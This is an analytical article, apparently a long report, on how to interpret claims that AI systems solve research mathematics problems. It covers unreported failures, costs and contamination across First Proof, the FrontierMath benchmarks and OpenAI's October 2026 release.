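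### Epoch AI's list of five shortcomings

An undisclosed denominator is one of five weaknesses that Adamczewski and Bloom list in the public evidence about AI and mathematics. They took the first four from Tao's August essay and added the fifth themselves. The August results illustrate all five:

| Shortcoming | What readers usually can't tell | The August results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting bias | How many problems the system failed on | Brown mentioned failures but gave no number |
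| Costs | How many attempts and how much computing it took | About $2,000 for the ten solutions, with no figure for failed problems |
| Human scaffolding | How much people steered the system | OpenAI credited the arguments to its system but didn't publish the prompts |
| Contamination | How much of the solution was already in the literature | Specialists traced key steps of two proofs to earlier papers |
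| Comparison across models | Whether another model could have done the same | OpenAI reported no other model's results on the ten problems |

The fifth shortcoming, the missing comparison, remains despite Levent Alpöge's test of Claude Fable, which solved five of the ten problems. The ten were on the list because Astra had solved them, so Astra's score on it was bound to be 100%.

Two equally good models might each try the same 200 problems and solve ten, with only five solved by both. If the first model's owner announces its ten and someone then runs the second model on those, the second model scores five out of ten and looks half as good. The result would be reversed if the second model's owner had announced first. Fable's five solutions are therefore compatible with Astra being much better, slightly better or no better.

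Zvi argues that OpenAI should have run at least its own model Sol on the same problems with a similar budget. A fair comparison would also have included the problems Astra failed to solve.

### Selected failures mislead too

Anyone who wants to show that AI systems are bad at mathematics can select results just as easily. Suppose a system solves 90% of problems of some kind. Someone who tries 20 of them has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9²⁰), and can post a failure and leave out the successes.

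A single failure is also weaker evidence than a single success. One correct proof shows that the system can prove the theorem, but after one failed attempt, another run, a clearer prompt or a larger budget might still have worked. If a system has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each run, three independent runs will all fail about a third of the time. Claiming that the system can't solve the problem requires many failed attempts, or an argument for why further attempts would also fail.

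Testing an old or weak model can also lead people to underestimate AI, even when the tester is unbiased. Henry Yuen, who is no AI sceptic, tried and failed to solve the quantum games problem with GPT-5.5. Anyone who concluded from this that AI couldn't solve it would have been wrong within a month. Models available at the same time can differ just as much. Of the five models in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, only the newest resolved anything, so a critic who tested any of the other four would have honestly reported a score of zero.

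Results also go out of date quickly. Tao's estimate of one or two per cent was a fair summary in January but would be badly misleading as a description of the systems available in December. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people mocked the leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers.

Informed people have also misjudged the pace of progress. In March 2025, Tamay Besiroglu bet Litt that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt gave odds of three to one against. Besiroglu's own best guess was just after 2030, slightly too late for him to win. Litt conceded in August 2026. No such paper had appeared yet, but Litt wrote that he had been wrong about what capabilities were necessary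 to produce one.

Critics can also draw the wrong conclusion from a fair objection. When Alpöge reported that Fable had solved half of the August problems, Gary Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had no control group and told readers that its PR department had "suckered" them. The missing control group undermines any claim that Astra was a big leap beyond existing models. But as Zvi argues, if Fable could also solve five of the problems, that is a reason to think better of Fable. It doesn't support doubts about AI in general.

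### Do very famous problems need a denominator?

One could argue that hidden failures aren't a concern for the most famous problems. There are only a few, and the AI companies have surely tried them all, so if AI solves one, readers can count the ones that remain unsolved.

The Millennium Prize Problems best support this reply. The Clay Mathematics Institute fixed the list in 2000, so no AI company could have tailored it to its model's strengths. Six of the seven problems were still open before September's announcement, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI tried all six, and at least a third of them, including Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, have been solved.

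For these problems, the reply is right about the denominator but not about the effort spent on each one. OpenAI's system produced about 300 billion tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) across everything it tried in September. About 130 billion of them went into resolving Navier–Stokes, which left about 170 billion for all the other problems together. The list therefore gives a reliable count of what AI has solved, but the problems still open didn't get an equal test because OpenAI redirected its agents partway through.

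The number of attempts is also unknown. Anthropic's summer attempt at the Riemann hypothesis is public, but other companies may have made unreported attempts. A solution to a famous problem is the best outcome of all these attempts across companies and models, so one can't infer from it how likely any one attempt was to succeed.

Six problems are also too few for a good estimate. If they were a random sample from a large pool of equally hard problems, a standard 95% confidence interval for two successes out of six would run from about 4% to 78%. But the Clay Institute chose them for their importance, which makes it even harder to generalize to other problems.

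Apart from a short official list, it is unclear which problems count as famous. Yuen, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote that he hadn't known about the Jacobian conjecture before its disproof in July. Many people probably first hear that a problem is famous when they read that an AI system has solved it. If problems are counted as famous because AI solved them, results on famous problems will overstate a system's ability, because nobody adds the equally well-known problems that the same system failed on.

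A longer list with a fixed rule for inclusion avoids this. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. The other 68 still count in the total, whether or not any company reports trying them. The 32% measures how fast well-known problems are now being resolved. It isn't the success rate of any one system, because it covers everyone's efforts, with any model, any number of attempts and any amount of human help.

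Older data give a rough idea of how unusual that speed is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracked conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that about half were resolved within 100 years. The estimate is shaky, as AI Impacts warns, partly because people may remember a conjecture only because somebody proved it. At that pace, one would expect about 0.35 of 100 open conjectures to be resolved in six months. The comparison is loose because the two lists differ. Still, unreported failures can't explain the gap between 0.35 and 32, since djbinder's count already includes the problems nobody solved.

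## Tests on problem sets fixed in advance

One remedy for unreported failures is to fix a list of problems before running any model on it, and then report every result. First Proof does this with problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published, so every problem is known to have a solution. FrontierMath Erdős uses open problems, so a success is new mathematics, but a failure may only mean that the problem is too hard for anyone to solve yet.

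### Ten lemmas in one week

First Proof began as an informal experiment. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted the statements of ten lemmas (minor theorems that lead up to a larger one) from papers they hadn't released yet. They had proofs of at most five pages, which they kept encrypted for a short time while anyone could try the problems with any AI system (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*).

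The organisers had already tried public models and got a confident-sounding proof of every lemma. Only the proofs of problems 9 and 10 were correct, according to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Even that result may overstate the models' ability, because a nearly identical proof of problem 9 turned out to exist already. An archived copy of Martin Hairer's website also contained a sketch of the proof of problem 1, though the models couldn't fill in the gaps. Excluding problems 1 and 9, the models solved one of the remaining eight.

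OpenAI and Google DeepMind each submitted answers to all ten. On 14 February, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the company's proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to at least five, because the company now believed its proof of problem 2 was wrong.

The post also describes a poorly controlled process. OpenAI's model was still in training that week, so its successes came from several versions. It solved problems 9 and 10 first, then problem 6, and problem 4 two days later. Staff sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that had looked promising, asked the model to expand parts of proofs after hearing from experts, and picked the best of a few attempts for some problems.

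DeepMind's agent Aletheia seemed to have solved six of the problems, although experts disagreed about one of them. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, put the combined total at up to eight. If it was eight, the two systems had solved only three of the same problems (5 + 6 − 8). Aletheia would then have scored 60% on a test made up of OpenAI's five successes, and OpenAI's model would have scored 50% on a test made up of Aletheia's six. Either test would have been biased in favor of the company whose announced results it used.

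Public models solved three problems, two in the organisers' attempts and one more in everyone else's that week. The companies solved eight, but they could have had better unreleased models, better harnesses or help from people. DeepMind said that nobody had intervened in Aletheia's work, but the organisers couldn't verify this. They also didn't formally grade the submissions, and found some of them nearly impossible to check, Harvard FAS reports. Daniel Litt told Howlett that, besides the solutions, the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

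### Four systems and thirty referees

In the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system had to be a model that the public could use by 28 May, or a harness that calls such models (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The organisers turned down offers to test companies' internal models, according to Harvard FAS. Excluding internal models made the results easier for outsiders to reproduce, but left open whether those models were much better.

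Contributors supplied problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless the provider kept no data. This guards against the kind of leak that Andreas Thom later suspected in the non-sofic case. Contributors also wrote down in advance how hard and novel they thought each problem was.

The organisers then gave each candidate problem to several strong models for up to 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that made the final list. The organisers discarded two candidates because the answer followed quickly from a published result. This screening makes the test harder than a random sample of lemmas. A system that scores 50% on it may do considerably better on the lemmas in a mathematician's ordinary work, since the screening models would have solved some of those.

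The four systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, one from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one from UCLA and one from Princeton. Each had 24 hours for the whole set, with no human input. They returned 39 solutions instead of 40 because the Zurich–Aarhus harness, ProofCouncil, had a technical fault on problem 6. The organisers gave the solutions animal names such as Ocelot and Marmot so that the thirty referees didn't know which system had written each one.

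A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees counted the correction of an error as minor if they would trust a specialist to make it without anyone checking it. This threshold is sensible because a proof that passes saves its user most of the work, while one that needs major revisions may not.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of the four systems. Two others received a solution that needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on problem 4. According to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), the best single system solved six or seven problems. Figures that First Proof released in October imply seven for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. If ProofCouncil did solve seven, the other three systems solved no additional problems.

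The contributors stated in advance how long the problems had taken people to solve, and these times were a poor guide to what the systems could do. Larry Guth had spent about two weeks on problem 4, using a third of his working time. Problem 5, which asks whether a certain randomly disturbed heat equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern, took three mathematicians four to five weeks. One of the systems solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees.

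Problem 2 shows that a system can pass by adapting a published proof. The problem is a variant of the question of how short a strip of paper can be and still be twisted into a Möbius band. Richard Schwartz worked on the original question for about four years, on and off, before publishing a proof in 2025. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with a surface that may stretch and shrink, so that nobody could simply quote the published theorem. Three systems solved the variant, all by translating his published proof to the new setting. Several solutions borrowed its wording and labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such a solution would have been flagged for plagiarism, but the rules didn't allow referees to fail a correct proof for bad citations.

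Referees also noticed that AI solutions often worked out the routine parts in great detail but explained the hardest step only briefly. Some cited "standard arguments" there, or papers that didn't contain the claimed result. This matches Hairer's complaint about how AI writes proofs, and it means a referee can't use the length of an explanation to find the difficult part.

Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. OpenAI and Anthropic have both donated to First Proof, which is a potential conflict of interest. However, the organisers don't pay themselves from these donations, and the anonymous grading would make it hard for a referee to favour a donor.

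### The third round: nine out of ten

First Proof (2026) published a third round on 14 October, with ten new problems that had proofs of at most 12 pages. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Wrong answers could earn negative scores, which gave a system a reason to leave a problem blank. The table also lists the underlying models, as given in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

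| System | Underlying model | Problems solved | Cost of all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | Five models, including GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself | 7 | $36 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

Anthropic's harness Siege and an academic harness called MerLean also took part. Jiang and colleagues report that one MerLean submission relied on an obsolete definition. Even in ProofCouncil, one loop replaced a better argument with a worse one, so a harness can evidently worsen an answer as well as improve it.

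Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, and First Proof concluded that open-weight systems are far behind. But Humanize was the only such system in the test, so a bad harness could partly explain the score of zero. The referees' judgments are better evidence for the gap. After reading the answers, they rated the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025.

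Astra alone cost about $5 for each problem it solved. ProofCouncil solved two more problems but cost $1,852 more, or $926 for each extra solution. Its citations were also better. Referees found them adequate in seven of its ten answers, against four of ten for Astra alone. Its writing was still weak, and only four of its answers got full marks for exposition.

In October, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's entry each solved two more problems than in June, and their costs fell, but ten problems per round are too few to show reliably that they improved. If ProofCouncil hadn't improved, and its 16 successes had been spread at random over the 20 problems of the two rounds, at least nine would have fallen in October about 29% of the time. Nobody knows whether the two sets were equally hard, either. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) calls First Proof probably the most comprehensive picture available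 to research mathematicians, but warns that it hasn't run long enough to extrapolate from.

The organisers publish the solutions after each round, so they can't reuse a set. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz had scored ten out of ten on the June problems by October. That score isn't comparable with ProofCouncil's seven. Ansatz had no web search, but the solutions had been public for months, and the score comes from data the authors supplied rather than from First Proof's referees. The next round, in January 2027, will again use new problems.

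### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Thomas Bloom has criticised using the whole Erdős catalogue as a benchmark, because many of its problems were obscure and easy. For FrontierMath Erdős, he therefore picked the open problems that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each solution had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026.

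Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the choice of problems reflects one mathematician's taste. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and a single new idea might solve several of them. The 68 conjectures also come from only 65 problems. One problem is to find how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colours. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each value has its own conjecture. A proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three conjectures and add more than four percentage points to a model's score.

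Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It could use Lean, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023, but not the internet. Each solution had to be a Lean proof that Comparator accepted.

In Adamczewski and Bloom's first run, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models resolved none. They were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, 5.1, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra disproved #74, a conjecture about infinite networks, in 15 hours for $218, and proved #126 in 16 hours for $247.

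Problem 126 concerns the primes that divide sums. For the numbers 1, 2 and 4, the sums of two different members are 3, 5 and 6, and the primes that divide at least one of them are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán showed in their first joint paper that n numbers always produce at least a constant times log n such primes. Erdős later asked for a proof that the number of primes grows faster than log n. Astra's best proof gives at least a constant times √n, which grows much faster than log n.

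GPT-6 Astra almost scored three. The test used a pre-release version with no published prices, so the harness charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half the real ones. Most of Astra's failed attempts had therefore spent over $540, not $300. Astra also disproved #1 in this run, but at a real cost of $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that result for exceeding the limit. The correction is fair but imperfect, because the budget display overstated what Astra had left, and Astra might have worked differently with the right figure.

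GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten First Proof problems for $3.60 a problem, but only two of the 68 Erdős problems in this set, with a limit of $300 a problem. The Erdős problems are open, specialists have failed to solve many of them for decades, and a solution also has to be written in Lean. Both scores are accurate, but they measure different things, and neither measures ability at research mathematics in general.

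### How much two successes out of 68 can show

Two out of 68 is 2.9%, but with so few successes the underlying rate is uncertain. If the 68 conjectures are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%. A model with a true rate of 10.2% would resolve two or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.4% would resolve two or more only about 3% of the time. For a model that resolved none, the interval runs from zero to about 5%, so the two intervals overlap heavily.

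Comparing two models directly also gives only weak evidence of a difference. If Astra and Sol were equally good, both successes would go to Astra by chance one time in four. Comparing Astra with all four other models together gives better evidence, because if all five were equally good, both successes would go to Astra only one time in 25.

Epoch AI also gave Astra extra attempts outside the benchmark run, with larger budgets and varying setups. Astra resolved #74 in all five extra attempts and #126 in all three, while Sol failed its only attempt at each. If Sol had the same chance as Astra on #74, the probability that the single failure in the six attempts (Astra's five and Sol's one) would be Sol's is one in six. For #126 the probability is one in four, and for both together it is one in 24, or about 4%. None of Astra's eight successes cost more than $300, so the larger budgets don't explain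 the difference. Astra was probably better than Sol on these two problems, but the scores of 3% and 0% weren't enough to establish that.

### What the extra attempts say about independence

Across all its attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once:

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
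| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | No successes |

Another seven conjectures remained unresolved. The table contains 14 successes in 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt on every conjecture had an independent 7% chance of success, the formula for repeated attempts gives about 13 conjectures resolved at least once. Astra resolved five, and ten of the 14 successes were on two of them. Success evidently depended much more on which conjecture Astra was working on than on which attempt it was.

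Luck played a part for the conjectures in between. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, is about networks of points and links. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture is that a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points, provided that n is at least k. When k = 3, this means that if a network has more than n/2 links, two of them must share a point.

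Astra's proof is surprisingly short. It counts the ways to order all n points and mark a later point linked to the first. If the network has m links, there are 2m × (n − 1)! ways, because each link can be used in two directions, the marked point can be in any of n − 1 places, and the other points can be in any order. Induction shows that there are at most (k − 2) × n! ways if the network does not contain the tree. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, as the conjecture requires.

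Astra found this argument in only one of three attempts, so a few failures don't mean it can't solve a conjecture. It would probably solve some of the 56 conjectures with no successes if it had a few more tries, but the data can't show which ones.

On first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of #74, and three among the four proofs of #126. As with the August results, this variety is some evidence against a single memorised source. The two disproofs of #1, however, were essentially the same.

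Problem 1, the most famous of the five, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists, but its proof doesn't show how large n has to be before the largest number can fall below a given fraction of 2ⁿ.

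The five resolutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The benchmark run had two official successes, at about $10,000 each, and also disproved #1, though over budget. The extra $200,000 or so resolved only two more conjectures, #548 and #571, at around $100,000 each. The average cost per solution is a bad guide to the cost of the next one, because the first attempts solve the conjectures that the model can solve every time.

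### How the Erdős list aged

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. That is a quarter of a list of unusually hard open problems, solved within about two months of the first results, so September's description of such breakthroughs as "still fairly uncommon" looks dated.

The 17 include solutions from Epoch AI's extra attempts and from outsiders, though, with no limit on budget or human help, so they aren't any single model's score. A model working alone for $300, under the benchmark's own rules, could still score 3% even when a quarter of the list has been solved.

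Published solutions will eventually enter the training data of new models. That hadn't happened by 29 October, because the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model tested by then was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. For later models, Epoch AI can drop the problems solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

This keeps copied proofs out of the comparison but distorts it in another way. If a future model's cutoff fell after October, the 17 solved problems would drop out and 51 would remain. Astra's two successes are among the 17, so Astra would score zero, as would any other model whose successes were all among them. The new model would beat them all by solving a single problem. The filtered list would still show whether the new model can solve something that nobody had solved before its cutoff, but the size of its lead over older models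 would mean very little.

### Tests that use a program as the referee

Epoch AI runs another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, whose solutions are objects that a program can check. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, any two of which agree in exactly half of their places. An ordinary computer can check a table in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Finding such a table is hard, and mathematicians had not managed it. In August 2026, a team of three people and Claude reported one.

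The benchmark had 50 problems at the end of July. Epoch AI writes a separate checking program, called a verifier, for each problem, which avoids the need for the thirty referees or for proofs written in Lean. But in July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers wouldn't reliably recognise correct solutions. It later removed a third because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough to check existed.

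That third case reflects a general weakness. If the object doesn't exist, no model can find it, and proving that it doesn't exist earns no credit. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable in this format. On a list of 50, that is 5 to 20 problems. A system that solved six would score 12%, but that would be 13% to 20% of the problems that had a solution. Nobody knows the highest possible score. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this problem because disproving a conjecture counts as much as proving it. A conjecture that Lean's axioms can't decide either way would still be impossible to solve.

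The number of problems "solved by AI" also depends on how solutions are labelled, so it can change even when no new problems are solved. In August, mathematicians solved a problem about a symmetry group called M23 with help from AI, and one of them said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. In September, it added the label "human + AI" for problems where AI was instrumental but didn't work alone, and relabelled several earlier solutions. It suggested counting problems with this label as solved by AI when an analysis allows only two categories.

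Fixing the problem list in advance also doesn't guarantee that all attempts are reported. In June, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on the benchmark's website. It also sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A company with a verifier can privately test as many candidate answers as it likes, so readers can't tell from a published success how many answers the company tried first.

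HorizonMath, a benchmark of 101 problems, works on a similar principle. Some of its problems ask for an object or a better bound, and others ask for an exact formula for a number that people can so far only calculate approximately. A program accepts a formula if it agrees with the known value to many decimal places. This is strong evidence but not proof. For example, e^(π√163) agrees with a whole number to 12 decimal places:

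262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

A check to 12 places would wrongly accept the whole number, but a check to 15 would reject it. Checking more digits makes such coincidences rarer, but a match to any number of digits is still not a proof. HorizonMath therefore advises treating accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. The test was supposed to need only arithmetic, but it also needs a language model, which can make mistakes, to reject answers that just copy out the digits or hide a numerical calculation inside the formula.

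HorizonMath, like FrontierMath: Open Problems, excludes most of mathematics. For example, it couldn't include the Erdős–Sós conjecture, because no single object would show that every sufficiently dense network contains every tree of a given size.

### What each design removes and what it adds

Each test deals with some of the five shortcomings that Adamczewski and Bloom found in company announcements: unreported failures, unknown costs, human help, contamination and the lack of comparison between models.

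| Test | Shortcomings it removes | Weaknesses it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First Proof, round one | Unreported failures, for those who answered all ten | No formal grading |
| First Proof, rounds two and three | All five, apart from borrowing from related papers | Ten problems per round, and new referees for every test |
| FrontierMath Erdős | All but contamination by related work | Few successes to compare, and a penalty for results that are hard to write in Lean |
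| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Selection of problems after the fact | Unsolvable problems, faulty verifiers and undisclosed attempts |
| HorizonMath | Selection of problems after the fact | Unsolvable problems, and accepted answers without proofs |

First Proof's later rounds are the most relevant test for a mathematician who wants help with a lemma, because the problems come from ordinary research and the referees judge an answer much as a colleague would. FrontierMath Erdős is a better test of whether AI can resolve important open problems without help, and its low scores are harder to dismiss than a high score on easier problems.

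In all of these tests, people still chose the problems by hand. First Proof's organisers balanced fields and difficulty, and Bloom picked personal favourites. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tries to avoid this by sampling conjectures at random from recent papers. Random sampling brings in more obscure and badly stated problems, but the success rate then applies to a definable population of problems rather than to one person's idea of a good problem.

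## Success rates over long lists of open problems

FrontierMath Erdős has only 68 conjectures, so one more success raises a model's score by about 1.5 percentage points. Lists of hundreds or thousands of problems give steadier figures. Since January 2026, several groups have tested AI systems on such lists or counted how many of the problems AI has solved. Their success rates range from 1% to 71%. Much of this spread comes from what each group put on its list and what it accepted as a solution, though the models also improved a lot over that time.

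### One or two per cent in January

The earliest of these figures, one to two per cent, comes from Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's database of AI attempts on Erdős problems. The successes clustered around the easier problems, so the rate was higher than average on those and lower on the rest. Tao thought at the time that even moderately difficult Erdős problems might remain out of reach, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

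Tao's caution was soon out of date. By August, AI systems had solved the unit distance conjecture (#90) and problems 146 and 183. Adamczewski and Bloom write that all three were famous in their fields and that mathematicians had already published many papers and partial results on them.

### 353 Erdős statements and 492 sequence conjectures

Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used one agent, which searches for proofs in Lean, to attempt every Erdős statement in Formal Conjectures, a public library of formalised open problems that Google DeepMind maintains. The agent resolved nine of the 353 Erdős statements in the library at the time, or 2.5%.

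Nine statements are fewer than nine problems. Some Erdős problems have several parts, each with its own statement in the library, and contributors had also formalised variants from the commentary around a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine statements back to seven problems:

| Problem | What the agent did | Is the problem resolved? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| #125, #152, #846 | Resolved the problem itself | Yes |
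| #26 | Disproved a weaker variant | Yes |
| #741 | Disproved one reading of "density" and proved another | Marked as solved, but a third reading is open |
| #12 | Settled two of three parts | No |
| #138 | Settled a variant that Erdős also posed | No |

Problem 26 counts because disproving a weaker claim also disproves the stronger one. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime is stronger than the claim that it is prime for all but finitely many n. Every positive multiple of 41 gives a composite value, which disproves both claims. Disproving the weaker variant of Problem 26, which Gérald Tenenbaum had posed, therefore gave a stronger result than the catalogue asked for. Resolving the variant of #138 did not settle the original question, which is still open.

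That leaves four problems that the agent unambiguously resolved. The library's 353 statements cover fewer than 353 problems, so the success rate per problem is at least 4/353, or 1.1%, and probably somewhat higher. Splitting problems into parts can also inflate the count of successes, as on #12, where the agent earned two without resolving the problem.

The same agent did better on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which lists sequences such as the primes, along with remarks about them. Many of the remarks are patterns that a contributor noticed in the known terms and couldn't prove. The agent resolved 44 of 492 such conjectures, or 8.9%.

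According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark that reuses these conjectures, the team started with 2,649 open conjectures. They prompted Gemini, Google's language model, to select 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous, and "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". An agent based on Gemini then wrote the Lean statements, and technical problems ruled out eight.

Leaving out trivial conjectures makes the list harder, while leaving out famous ones and favouring good candidates for automated proof makes it easier. If the agent would have failed on all 2,157 conjectures left off the list, its success rate over the whole collection would be 1.7%. It would surely have solved some of them, including trivial ones, so the true rate is higher, but it can't be calculated from the 8.9% success rate on the list.

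Sequence conjectures are less likely than most open problems to be stated incorrectly in Lean, because they generally involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. However, Adamczewski and Bloom call the significance of these conjectures uncertain. A conjecture can remain open in the encyclopedia for years because nobody has had a reason to work on it.

*OEIS Open* found that neither a more elaborate harness nor an offline library of mathematics papers changed accuracy compared with a basic agent that had minimal tools. On First Proof, by contrast, the harness ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone. This may be because a short conjecture about whole numbers leaves less for a harness to organise than a lemma from a research paper does.

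### OpenAI's October release: 722 papers and about 4,000 problems

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 draws on a far longer list. Citing the company's repository, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems during the evaluation. The 722 published papers fall into 372 families of results.

One family can contain several theorems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists the papers on the Unique Games Conjecture as a single family. Roughly, the conjecture is that if P ≠ NP, then for certain systems of constraints, no fast method can tell those where almost all constraints can hold at once from those where almost none can. The family also includes direct proofs about other problems, such as vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. A simple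 method finds a set at most twice as large as necessary, and a paper in the family proves that guaranteeing any smaller factor is NP-hard.

Leech and colleagues report how OpenAI classified the 372 families. It claims full solutions for 63% and solutions of special cases for another 27%. When they wrote, on 10 October, 42% had a complete Lean proof. Set against the number of problems posed, these shares become:

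| Stage | Approximate number | Share of problems posed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems posed | 4,000 | 100% |
| Families with any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solutions, by OpenAI's classification | 234 | 5.9% |
| Families with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

The last row may include problems that aren't in the row above it, because a Lean proof can establish a special case as well as a full solution. The 3.9% will rise as OpenAI adds formalisations, even if the model solves nothing new. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

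Whether a result counts as a full solution or a special case can depend on the problem's wording. One paper rules out 5 as the answer to the plane-colouring problem. This fully answers the question "are five colours enough?", but leaves open whether the exact number is 6 or 7.

The first percentage also divides the number of families by the number of problems, which can undercount successes. If OpenAI posed vertex cover and the Unique Games Conjecture separately, the percentage counts their shared family as one success, although it contains at least two. If each of the 722 papers had resolved its own posed problem, the share would be 18% instead of 9%. That assumption is extreme because many papers only support or extend others in their family.

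### Corrections to the October papers

A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts within a day of their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at this level.

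Errors can spread because the papers build on one another. One 62-page paper addresses Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers and concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new papers from the release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

Even so, errors are unlikely to change the overall rate much. About 216 families lacked a complete Lean proof. If a tenth of those results were wrong, about 350 families would remain, or 8.8% of the problems posed. OpenAI's choice of problems affects the rate far more than such errors would.

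### What OpenAI didn't explain about the list

OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how it chose the 4,000 problems, although a week earlier the advisory group AGMAI had asked companies to disclose this. If staff picked each problem because it seemed important and promising, the 9% success rate applies to a carefully chosen set. If a program collected the problems from the literature, many might be obscure or badly stated, and 9% would understate the model's success rate on well-posed problems.

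ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) gives some indication of which problems the model solved. Language models compared pairs of problems by importance, and a statistical model combined the comparisons into a ranking. By Leech and colleagues' count, the release contains apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems.

If OpenAI posed all 500, the model solved 18% of them. If it posed fewer, the rate on those was higher. The remaining 282 families would then come from at least 3,500 other problems, a rate of at most about 8%. This calculation assumes that each of the 90 proofs belongs to its own family. The model apparently did better on the important problems than on the rest, though one would expect the opposite if it solved only neglected questions. The difference may also arise because OpenAI published every success on a major problem and left out some on minor ones.

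According to Constantin, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. That rules out much human steering during the successful runs, but it leaves open how many runs each problem got. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published prompts for only ten results.

They also estimate that the computing for an average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, and each problem got one attempt, the whole list cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the 234 full solutions.

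### Two results outside the standard procedure

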